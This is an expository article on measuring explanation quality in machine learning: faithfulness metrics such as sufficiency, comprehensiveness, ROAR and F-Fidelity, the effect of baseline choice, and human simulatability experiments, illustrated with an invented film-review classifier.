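# Faithfulness and usefulness as measures of explanation quality in machine learning

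## What an explanation can be judged against

In machine learning, an explanation is information about why a model produced an output. The recipient may be a person, such as a doctor or an auditor, or another model. The most widely used models perform too many calculations for anyone to follow, so researchers have devised many methods for producing explanations and nearly as many for scoring them. Some scores measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Others measure usefulness, which is what a recipient can do after reading the explanation. An explanation can score well on one and badly on the other, and "usefulness" covers at least two different abilities.

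### One review, two explanations

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. For example, a classifier might label film reviews positive or negative. Given the invented review "This sequel is slow, and the jokes are stale," it might output a probability of 0.94 for negative and so predict negative, as any human reader would.

An attribution is an explanation that scores or highlights parts of the input, such as words or pixels, by their importance to the output. A simple method is to delete each word in turn and record how far the probability falls. If deleting "sequel" lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.40, while deleting "stale" lowers it only to 0.91 and deleting "slow" to 0.92, the attribution gives "sequel" a score of 0.54, "stale" 0.03 and "slow" 0.02. Perhaps the model relies on "sequel" because most reviews of sequels in its training data were negative.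 LIME, a widely used method from 2016, instead fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on many altered copies of the input and reports the weights as scores.

A written explanation gives the reasons in ordinary sentences, and the model being explained often writes it. For this review, it might read, "The reviewer found the film slow and the humour stale."

Judged on faithfulness, the attribution is much the better of the two. The usual check is a removal-based score: delete the cited parts of the input, or keep only those parts, and measure the change in the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of language datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, proposed scores of this kind. Deleting "sequel" costs the prediction 0.54. If deleting both "slow" and "stale" leaves the probability at 0.89, the words that the written explanation cites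 are worth 0.05. (The comparison flatters the attribution a little, since the same operation both produced it and scored it.)

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, or how closely it matches one that a person would give. The order reverses on this measure, because people asked to mark the evidence in this review would mark "slow" and "stale", and few would mark "sequel". DeYoung and colleagues measure plausibility by the overlap between the words a model cites and the words people marked. High overlap does not establish that the model used those words. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that when a model gets an item wrong, a written explanation defending the correct label will, perversely, resemble the human explanation more closely than one defending the label the model chose. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin,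 Paley and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation.

An explanation can also be judged by simulatability, which is how well a recipient can predict the model's outputs. The two main tests are forward simulation, in which the recipient predicts the output on a new input, and counterfactual simulation, in which the recipient sees the output for one input and predicts the output for a changed version of it. If the review is changed to "This film is slow, and the jokes are stale," someone who has read the attribution will correctly expect the label to flip to positive, while someone who has read the written explanation will expect it to stay negative. The simulatability gain is prediction accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it, to exclude what the recipient could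 have guessed from the input.

An explanation can improve predictions of a model's output simply by giving the output away, a problem called label leakage. For example, "This is a negative review because the film is bad" lets anyone name the output for that review but conveys nothing about how the model arrives at its outputs. One of several defences is to train a student model to imitate the explained model, with explanations available during training but not at test time. A simulator model, by contrast, reads an explanation and predicts the explained model's output in place of a human participant.

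Finally, an explanation can be judged by whether it gives its recipient task knowledge, meaning knowledge of the correct answers to the problem rather than the model's answers. The written explanation would help a newcomer to English learn what makes a review negative, whereas they would learn from the attribution that sequels are bad.

### The task, the model and the gap between them

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, put the difference between predicting the model and knowing the task into mathematical form. Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of labels. The task is a function f: X → Y that gives each input its correct label. The model is a second function g: X → Y that gives each input the label the model outputs. Training usually aims to bring g close to f, and usually falls somewhat short. Model error is an indicator of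 where the two part:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and z(x) = 0 otherwise.

A person has an approximation of each function, and an experiment on human understanding measures how close one of these approximations is to the actual function. When there are only two labels, the values of any two of the three functions at an input determine the value of the third. For example, someone who sees the output "negative" and knows it is wrong also knows that the correct answer is "positive".

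For the invented classifier, three reviews are enough to pull f and g apart.

| Review | Correct label, f | Model's label, g | Model error, z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This sequel is slow, and the jokes are stale. | negative | negative | 0 |
| This film is slow, and the jokes are stale. | negative | positive | 1 |
| This sequel is a delight. | positive | negative | 1 |

Someone who infers from the attribution the rule "sequels are negative, everything else is positive" predicts g correctly in all three cases but f in only one. A competent reader who ignores the model predicts f correctly in all three cases but g in only one. Simulatability measures how well a person predicts g, and task knowledge measures how well they predict f, so the same answers can be perfect on one measure and poor on the other.

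Real classifiers are right more often than this one, which makes the two abilities harder to tell apart in an experiment. A person who always gives the correct label will predict the model's output exactly as often as the model is right. The film-review classifier that Hase and Bansal (2020) tested in *Evaluating Explainable AI* was right on about 81% of reviews, so a reader with no idea how it worked could have predicted its output about 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore selected test reviews so that correct and incorrect outputs were equally common, which lowers such a reader's score to 50%. One review was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Most people would call that negative, but the classifier output positive, and LIME's weights for "funny" and "moment" outweighed the −0.23 it gave to "sucks".

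Chen and colleagues examined 32 papers that tested machine explanations on people, and could classify every quantitative measure of understanding as being about the task's true decision boundary (f), the model's decision boundary (g) or the model's errors (z). Experiments in which people make decisions with a model's help measure how well they understand f. Asking people to predict the model's output, answer what-if questions about the model or pick out its most influential feature measures how well they understand g. Recording whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong measures how well they understand z.

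Faithfulness is not among these measures because it compares the explanation with the model and involves no recipient. The function g does not fully capture it either, because g only gives the label for each input, and two models could in principle compute the same g through different internal processes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models, found that many tests of faithfulness rely on an unstated assumption that rules out this possibility, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The assumption is convenient and may often be roughly true, but a removal-based score cannot check it because the score is based only on outputs for altered inputs.

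The distinction also determines when testing task knowledge makes sense. If human judgement defines the correct label, as it does for the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article, ordinary readers already know f and can't learn anything about it from an explanation. Chen and colleagues call these emulation tasks and contrast them with discovery tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or spotting fake hotel reviews, where people do not know f well. An explanation could in principle help with discovery tasks, but Chen and colleagues prove that one derived from g alone adds nothing about f beyond the prediction unless the recipient has some intuition about the task.

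### Two meanings of "useful"

Researchers have used "usefulness" and "utility" for both abilities, sometimes in papers that look alike at first sight. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments on image classifiers with 1,150 participants. Participants studied K images along with the model's predictions, and some of them also saw attributions. All then predicted the model's output on new images with no explanation in view. The score of an explanation method is a ratio:

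Utility-K = P(trained with explanations, the person's answer = g(x)) / P(trained without them, the person's answer = g(x)).

A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. Colin and colleagues stress that they deliberately left the correct label f(x) out of the formula. They also withheld the correct labels during training because, they argue, the labels serve no purpose there and could bias participants.

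Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, define "human utility" against f. A participant answers a question, reads a written explanation from a language model, and answers again. The explanation counts as useful if the first answer was wrong and the second is right, and as not useful if the second answer is wrong. If both answers were right, the verdict is "unsure", since the participant may have already known the answer. "Right" always means correct, whatever the model answered. Joshi and colleagues still describe the set-up as similar to forward simulation, which is true of the procedure, since in both cases people answer with and without an explanation and the experimenter compares the answers. They chose question sets on which people do not already outperform language models, a restriction needed to test task knowledge but not simulatability.

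When a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly and an explanation persuades a participant to accept that answer, the participant has succeeded by the standard of Colin and colleagues, but the explanation has failed by that of Joshi and colleagues. Neither standard is mistaken, but a reader who sees only that an explanation method "improved usefulness" cannot tell which standard it met.

The double meaning persists. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, use "usefulness" for simulatability, and explicitly tell participants to predict what "the robot" will answer, not what they themselves believe. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also presents simulatability as a shift from internal faithfulness to "downstream utility". Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses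 "utility" for helping people reach a concrete goal, and lists predicting the model's behaviour and making better decisions as two such goals. Each usage is defensible. The safest way to compare results is to check whether the experimenters scored the answers against g or against f, rather than rely on the term they used.

### Where the vocabulary came from

The term "simulatability" first described models rather than explanations. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used it for models where a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A short decision tree might qualify, but Lipton noted that a sufficiently deep tree, or a linear model with enough features, would not, so neither kind of model is inherently interpretable. He treated explanations produced after the fact separately, and warned that developers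 who tune them to satisfy an audience might end up with "misleading but plausible explanations".

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea into experiments. In their forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and must give the model's output "regardless of the true output", a phrase that already separates g from f. In their counterfactual simulation, people see an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020) revised both tasks. They noted that forward simulation is trivial if the explanation contains the predicted probability, as LIME's does, so they tested people on inputs other than the explained ones. They also reversed the counterfactual task, so that the experimenter edits the input and the participant predicts the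 result. This version is far easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits, and it is now what "counterfactual simulation" usually means.

The pairing of faithfulness with plausibility owes most to Jacovi and Goldberg, who trace "faithful" interpretation back to work from 1985 and complain that many authors had conflated the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge would have no reason to doubt it. Usage is still inconsistent. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field's mathematical definitions and found papers using the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.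 "Fidelity", for instance, often means faithfulness. The boundary between faithfulness and simulatability is also disputed, since Hong and Roth class simulatability as a special case of faithfulness.

### Who needs which answer

An auditor has to establish whether a model complies with the law, which according to Chen and colleagues means knowing g and where it errs. If a lending model relies on an applicant's race, an explanation in terms of income is worse than none, however reasonable it sounds. An auditor therefore needs faithfulness above all and can accept a long, technical explanation to get it. According to Gilpin and colleagues, auditors also need a record of the training data and of the human decisions around the model, which no explanation of a single prediction supplies.

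Developers use explanations to find model errors. When debugging, they usually know the right answers already, so understanding g better shows them where it departs from f. Gilpin and colleagues mention an attribution for a cancer classifier that highlighted the hospital's name printed on the scan. The explanation was faithful to the model, and it was useful to a developer because it revealed the model's fault.

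A doctor looking at the same scan wants to know whether this patient has cancer, which is a question about f. The highlighted hospital name is no evidence of disease. The highlight may still be useful, but only because the doctor knows this and can discount the prediction. According to Gilpin and colleagues, doctors want the relevant factors in order of importance, a comparison with similar patients, and some idea of how the prognosis would shift if a factor changed. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that the best way to test an explanation meant for diagnosis is to have doctors make diagnoses with it.

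A learner also needs f, but must later manage without the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a system that offers students hints on their homework. Researchers judge the system by the students' scores on a later test. Predicting the system has no value in itself to a student, and where the system is wrong, a student who has learned to predict it perfectly may have learned its mistakes.

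## Measuring how strongly an explanation drives a prediction

Removal-based scores require no human participants, only repeated runs of the model on inputs with parts deleted. Their main weakness is that deleting parts can change the output simply because the resulting input is unlike those the model was trained on.

### Keeping the cited words and deleting them

The two removal-based scores that DeYoung and colleagues proposed for ERASER are called sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Let x be the input, r the cited words and x \ r the input without them, and let p(·) be the probability that the model assigns to the label it predicted for x. Then:

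sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x \ r)

Suppose the attribution for the invented review highlights its two top-scoring words, "sequel" and "stale". The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.94 on the full review, 0.90 on the two highlighted words alone, and 0.35 on the remaining text, "This is slow, and the jokes are." Sufficiency is 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04, and comprehensiveness is 0.94 − 0.35 = 0.59.

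Lower sufficiency scores are better, because they mean that the cited words nearly reproduce the prediction by themselves. The name is a little misleading, since the score measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only those words. Comprehensiveness measures the loss when the cited words are removed, so higher is better. Either score can be negative. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in ERASER, LIME's average sufficiency was −0.079, so the model was on average more confident given only the cited words than given the whole passage. A negative comprehensiveness score is more troubling, because it means that the model became more confident in its answer after losing the words that supposedly explained it.

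Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect different faults. If a review calls a film dull in four places and the explanation cites only one of them, that word alone may reproduce the prediction, so sufficiency is good. Comprehensiveness is poor because deleting the word changes little while the other three remain. The reverse can happen if the explanation for "not funny" cites only "not". Deleting "not" may flip the label, so comprehensiveness is good, but sufficiency is poor because "not" alone gives the model almost no evidence.

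### Curves and flips

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness treat the cited words as a set, but most attributions also rank the parts of the input. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two scores for image classifiers that test this ranking. For the deletion score, the evaluator blacks out pixels a few at a time, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Lower is better, since a good attribution makes the probability fall early. For the insertion score, the evaluator starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, so a larger area under the resulting curve is better.

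In the invented review, the order of deletion changes the average height of the probability curve. Deleting "sequel" and then "stale" lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.40 and then to 0.35, an average height of about 0.52 over the two steps. Deleting "stale" first lowers it from 0.94 to 0.91 and then to 0.35, an average of about 0.78. Comprehensiveness for the pair is 0.59 in either order.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested their own attribution method, also named RISE, on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using the ImageNet photo collection. They reported a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727 for RISE, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. RISE had a natural advantage because it estimates importance by running the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image, which is close to what the test does. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*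 (2022) extends the curves to models that output a number instead of a class, and cites an image from the RISE work in which covering about 4% of the pixels changed the classification.

A decision-flip test records only whether the predicted label changes. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) examines two versions. The first deletes the most important word and scores 1 if the label flips and 0 otherwise, so higher is better. The second deletes words in order of importance until the label flips and reports the fraction deleted, so lower is better. Deleting "sequel" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.40, below one half, so the label flips. The invented attribution therefore scores 1 on the first test and 1/9, or about 0.11, on the second.

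Testing whether a prediction flips suits models that choose actions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, used two such tests on agents that follow written directions through a building. The agent's chosen action should change when the evaluator deletes the words cited by the explanation, and stay the same when the evaluator keeps only those words. Deleting words midway through the route does not work, because the agent read them at earlier steps and may carry the information forward. The researchers therefore deleted the words before the agent set off, forced it along its original path, and compared its choice at the step in question with its original choice.

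### What the evaluator has to choose

All of these scores depend on how much text the evaluator removes. An explanation that cites the entire input gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so methods can be compared fairly only when their explanations are the same length. DeYoung and colleagues proposed either citing as many words as people marked on average in that dataset, or repeating the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the results. The percentages make long and short texts comparable in principle, but the average input in ERASER ranges from 16 words or word fragments in one dataset to 4,761 in another. The top 1% of an average input is therefore less than one item in the first dataset and about 48 in the second.

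Even the averaging differs between papers. DeYoung and colleagues divide the sum by the number of cut-offs plus one, counting the case in which nothing has been removed, while Chan and colleagues divide by the number of cut-offs. With five cut-offs, a comprehensiveness of 0.30 by the second formula would be 0.25 by the first.

The evaluator must also decide how to handle the gap left by removed input. In text, the gap can be closed up or filled with a neutral mask symbol, but removed pixels must be replaced with something, such as black, grey, blur or noise. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for their deletion curve because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so blurring would not remove enough. For their insertion curve, they started from a blurred image because restoring pixels on a plain background can create misleading shapes.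 An oval patch, for instance, may lead the classifier to output "balloon".

Scores also differ, less visibly, in whether they follow the label the model predicted or the correct one. ERASER's scores follow the predicted label. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes a common alternative, which takes the model's accuracy on the full inputs and subtracts its accuracy on the same inputs without the cited parts. In the notation introduced earlier, this compares g with f, and it can give a faithful explanation a low score. For example, the invented classifier wrongly labels "This sequel is a delight" negative. If deleting "sequel" makes it output "positive", the classifier goes from wrong (0) to right (1), so the review contributes 0 − 1 = −1 before averaging, even though the deletion confirms that "sequel" was responsible for the prediction. This distortion is larger for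 less accurate models.

Finally, the scores have no natural zero. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored random orderings of the words:

| Word scores, film reviews | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human marks (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
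| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Gradient scores measure how sharply the output responds to small changes in each word's internal representation, and attention scores are weights that the model computes while combining words. LIME's comprehensiveness of 0.187 is well below the invented 0.59 but more than three times the random figure. Ranking the three real methods by plausibility instead of comprehensiveness would reverse their order, since LIME agreed least with human marks and attention, which had the lowest comprehensiveness, agreed most. Scores also depend on the model being explained, because an explanation can hardly identify what drives a prediction if nothing in the input drives it much. On ERASER's medical-trial dataset, where the classifier performed badly (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.429), comprehensiveness was between −0.002 and 0.046 for every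 method.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A photograph with most of its pixels painted grey is unlike any image that an image classifier was trained on, so the classifier's output may be close to arbitrary. Because of this out-of-distribution problem, a large fall in probability may be weak evidence of which pixels mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much removing pixels can lower accuracy by making images unfamiliar to the network. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photos correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photo with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, so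 most of the original drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked fraction of pixels with the average colour, trains a new model on the altered training set, and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method. Hooker and colleagues averaged five training runs at each setting and repeated the procedure, removing up to 90% of the pixels. Three standard attribution methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two others, which combine many noisy copies of an attribution by squaring or by taking the variance, did far better than random.

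Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell almost as soon as they began removing features, which made the worst possible ranking look reasonably good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

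Retraining, however, means that the evaluator tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. Suppose an evaluator deletes "sequel" from every review and retrains the invented classifier. The new classifier will probably learn to use words such as "slow" and "stale", and its accuracy may even rise. The attribution then fails by ROAR's standard, even though the original classifier did rely on "sequel". Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the difficulty with redundant features. They recommend testing many removal levels, so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows the level at which the last of the redundant features was removed. This helps to locate redundant information but does not establish which copy of it the original model used.

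Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring attribution maps usually improves their ROAR scores. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, implies that blurring a map without using the model cannot add information about the model. Yet one type of blur lowered the retrained accuracy, which ROAR counts as better, in 74 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 76. The figures were 76 and 78 for ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce ROAR's confounds. The direction was mostly consistent, though some of the individual differences were small.

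The likely cause is the shape of the deleted region. On a dataset of bird photos, a model retrained with half of the pixels deleted at random reached 71% accuracy, because neighbouring pixels could stand in for the missing ones. With a single random rectangle of the same area deleted instead, accuracy was 28%. Neither deletion used any knowledge of the model. Blurring an attribution merges its scattered peaks into blobs, and deleting blobs removes more of the picture's content. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR ranking is not by itself evidence that an attribution contains more information about the model.

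A retrained model can also recognise the class from the outline of what is missing, for example if an attribution method always marks a bird-shaped region in photos of birds. Zheng and colleagues avoid this with F-Fidelity, in which the evaluator fine-tunes a copy of the model (continues its training for a while) on inputs with up to a fixed fraction β of their parts deleted at random, without reference to any explanation. At test time, the evaluator deletes a random sample of the parts the explanation cites, never exceeding that fraction of the whole input, and averages over samples. If β is 0.1 and an explanation cites 100 words of a 200-word review, each test deletes at most 20 of the cited words, which keeps the gaps within the range used in fine-tuning. The same copy can be used for every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each.

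To check the method, Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into attributions, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. They then correlated this ranking with the one each score produced. For scores based on removing the cited parts, a correlation of −1 meant a perfect match and +1 meant an exact reversal.

| Small-photo dataset CIFAR-100, removal scores | Noise added to SmoothGrad-Squared | Noise added to Grad-CAM |
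| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

SmoothGrad-Squared is one of the two methods that did well under ROAR, and Grad-CAM is a popular method that produces coarse, blob-like maps. For Grad-CAM, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the known order, while F-Fidelity was right more often than wrong but well short of perfect. On a second image dataset, F-Fidelity matched the known order for both methods. The experiment assumes that the original attributions were better than noise. Also, the fine-tuned copy starts from the same parameters as the model being explained but is still not quite the same model.

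The same experiments suggest that the remedies matter more for some scores than for others. On both image datasets, scores based on keeping only the cited parts recovered the right order overall without retraining or fine-tuning. On a dataset of short film-review sentences, scores based on removing the cited parts also did so without either remedy. Strange inputs may therefore be less of a problem when evaluating text attributions than image attributions, although a handful of datasets is too few to be sure.

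### Rankings that change with the replacement value

Whether or not the model was trained on inputs with parts removed, the evaluator must choose what replaces those parts, usually called the baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photos, changing only the baseline. They used noise, single colours, local averages and filters that keep part of the image's fine or coarse structure. The ranking of the methods changed markedly from one baseline to the next, so a researcher could probably find a baseline that puts a preferred method first.

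Picard and colleagues prove that this instability arises even for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose a model has weights 3 and 1, and an input has values 1 and 5. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is 3 for the first feature and 5 for the second, so the best attribution ranks the second feature higher. Adding random noise instead changes the output by the weight times the noise, regardless of the feature's value, so the first feature matters three times as much as the second. Methods that multiply weight by value are therefore optimal under the first baseline, and methods that report the weight alone are optimal under the second. They can disagree without either being wrong, because the two baselines measure different properties of the model.

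Insertion scores looked much steadier, with fairly consistent rankings when Picard and colleagues compared 11 baselines on 14,000 explanations, but they traced this consistency to a flaw. They measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by its distance from the nearest ordinary image in the network's internal representation. Insertion got 80% of its score from steps where the images were far from any ordinary image, while deletion got 80% from early steps, where they were not. Insertion may therefore mainly favour whichever attribution most quickly turns a meaningless image into a recognisable one.

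*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already recommended deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image. It also found that deletion favors sharp attribution maps, while insertion favors spread-out ones because they restore useful secondary detail early. A method that does better than its rivals on one score and worse on the other may differ from them in little more than how spread out its maps are.

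A good baseline would remove the information in a region while keeping the input similar to those the model normally receives. Picard and colleagues found that existing baselines achieve one of these aims at the expense of the other. A blur, for example, keeps an image fairly natural by leaving some of its content in place. They propose generating, for each model, an image that produces zero activity in the layer just before the output, and filling the removed regions with pieces of it. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

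Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test to choose baselines for *DocXEval*, their large comparison of attribution methods for models that process scanned documents. They replaced random parts of the documents, from 10% to 80%, and picked the baseline that damaged the model's performance least. They reason that every replacement removes information, so extra damage is more likely to come from strangeness. But the trade-off that Picard and colleagues found suggests that the least damaging baseline could also be the one that removes the least information. Checking how much the model can still infer from the replaced regions would help to show whether a baseline does less damage because it is less strange or because it removes less information.

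No choice of baseline solves the problem, because a model always needs some input and "without this word" therefore has no single meaning. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, give two standard definitions. One replaces the missing feature with values from a reference, regardless of the rest of the input, while the other averages over values that would be likely given the rest of the input. The two agree only if the features are statistically independent, which neighbouring words and pixels are not. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on such assumptions and that researchers should report them. The same advice applies to the scores. A ranking that holds under several reasonable baselines deserves more trust than one computed with a software library's default.

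### Scores that disagree with each other

Even with the baseline fixed, different scores can rank the same explanations differently. Chan and colleagues compared four attributions for the one-sentence review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's attribution had the worst sufficiency of the four, and the one from deleting each word in turn had the best. The two swapped places when scored by the fraction of words needed to flip the label.

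To decide which scores to trust, Chan and colleagues defined diagnosticity. If explanation u is more faithful than explanation v, the diagnosticity of a score F is the probability that F also rates u above v:

D(F) = P(F rates u above v | u is more faithful than v)

No set of explanations with known faithfulness exists, so they approximated one by pairing an attribution from an established method with a set of random numbers for the same input. If the attribution is more faithful than the random numbers with probability above 1 − ε, the estimate of D(F) is off by less than ε. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models, BERT (a widely used language model) and a smaller convolutional network.

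| Score | Better direction | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average model runs per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Importance–output correlation | higher | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction of words to flip | lower | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
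| Flip on deleting top word | 1 | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Monotonicity here is the correlation between the words' importance and the model's probability as the evaluator adds the words back one by one. The importance–output correlation instead correlates each word's importance with the model's probability after the evaluator deletes that word.

The last row is far below the 50% expected from a coin toss because ties count as failures. Deleting one word rarely flips a label, so the score is usually 0 for both the real and the random attribution. In the fraction test, a model that outputs "negative" for an empty input may keep a negative prediction however many words are deleted, even if the attribution is good. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which give the best results and require little computation.

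Even comprehensiveness rated random numbers at least as highly as a real attribution on roughly a quarter of inputs. This makes it unreliable for judging a single explanation, though averaging over thousands of inputs will remove much of the noise. Random numbers are also easy to distinguish from a real attribution, so a score that can do so may still fail to separate two decent methods. The test also assumes that established methods are more faithful than chance. Hooker and colleagues found several gradient-based methods no better than random on images, and Chan and colleagues used two gradient-based methods on text. If some established methods are no more faithful than chance, the test penalizes a score for correctly rating them no higher than random numbers.

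Saifullah and colleagues studied agreement between faithfulness scores on a larger scale, with 13 attribution methods, four models and eight document datasets. They correlated the rankings that the scores produced. Sufficiency, two measures based on deletion curves and two based on correlating importance with changes in the output all agreed strongly with one another. A score that compares summed importance with the change in output when random groups of features are removed agreed moderately with these, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65. Monotonicity and infidelity, a noise-based score, did not agree with any of the other scores.

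The name "monotonicity" refers to two different calculations, which may explain why it failed for Saifullah and colleagues when Chan and colleagues found it nearly as good as sufficiency. Chan and colleagues used a correlation, while Saifullah and colleagues used a yes-or-no test that returns 0 if the curve dips even once, and it returned 0 most of the time. Infidelity produced nearly identical values for almost every method. When a score doesn't distinguish between explanations, an evaluator should suspect the score before concluding that the explanations are equally faithful.

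Scores can agree strongly on average and still conflict on individual inputs, as with the cop story. The agreement is also weaker evidence of validity than it looks, because Saifullah and colleagues used the same baselines for all their replacement-based scores, so an unsuitable baseline could distort them all in the same way. They also used those baselines to compute the attributions. Occlusion, which slides a patch of baseline values across the input and records the effect on the output, ranked as the most faithful method, but its procedure is also the most similar to that of the scores. It may well deserve the ranking, but a test with a different baseline would be more convincing. Many of the gaps between methods were also too small to be statistically significant, even where the raw ranks looked far apart.

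### What a high score licenses

An evaluator may conclude that the parts of the input an explanation cites affect the model's output if the explanation scores well against random orderings, with more than one baseline and on inputs the model can handle. This conclusion applies only to the inputs and kinds of removal tested. It is weaker if a developer has optimised the explanations to raise the score. Written explanations that cite reasons rather than particular words need other causal tests.

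Readers can infer different rules from the same high-scoring explanation. Suppose two people see the invented review with "sequel" and "stale" highlighted, an explanation with a sufficiency of 0.04 and a comprehensiveness of 0.59. One infers that the classifier marks down every sequel, and the other that it marks down only sequels with tired jokes. Asked how the classifier will label "This sequel is a delight", the first will correctly predict "negative" and the second will wrongly predict "positive". The scores show that the two words matter to this prediction, but not what rule connects them to it. Experiments in which readers try to predict the model's output can test whether they work out that rule.

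## Testing whether people can predict the model

Someone who has worked out a model's rule from an explanation should be able to predict the model's outputs on inputs that come without explanations. Experiments can test this, but participants may also predict well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Hase and Bansal were the first to control for four of these reasons in a single study, so their design is a good guide for such experiments.

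### The two procedures

Their forward simulation test has four phases. The participant first studies 16 inputs, each with its correct label and the model's output but no explanation. Next, without looking back at those examples, the participant predicts the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. The participant then studies the same 16 examples with explanations. In the last phase, the participant predicts the model's outputs on the new inputs again, still without looking back at the examples. The simulatability gain is accuracy in the last phase minus accuracy in the second.

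Suppose one of the 16 examples is the review "This sequel is slow, and the jokes are stale," which the classifier labels negative. A participant who sees only the label will probably attribute it to "slow" and "stale", and expect a negative label for any review that calls a film slow. When the example is shown again with "sequel" highlighted, the participant can drop that theory and change some answers.

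Counterfactual simulation has two rounds. In the first, participants see an input, its correct label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predict the model's output for the edited version. The second round repeats the same items and adds an explanation of the original output. The explanation stays in view, so participants don't have to rely on memory.

One item used the review that begins "Pretty much sucks", which the classifier had labelled positive. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Before participants saw explanations, three of six answers correctly predicted that the output would stay positive. After they saw explanations from LIME or a second method, five of six did. The edit had kept "funny" and "moment", the words that LIME's explanation counted as positive. The program that generated the edits often produced sentences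 like this one, which no reviewer would write. Hase and Bansal kept them because the model produces an output for any input, and they wanted to cover all of its possible behaviour.

### Four controls and the errors they prevent

The first control is to test people on inputs other than the explained ones, so that the explanations don't give away the answers. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same inputs to explain the model and to test people.

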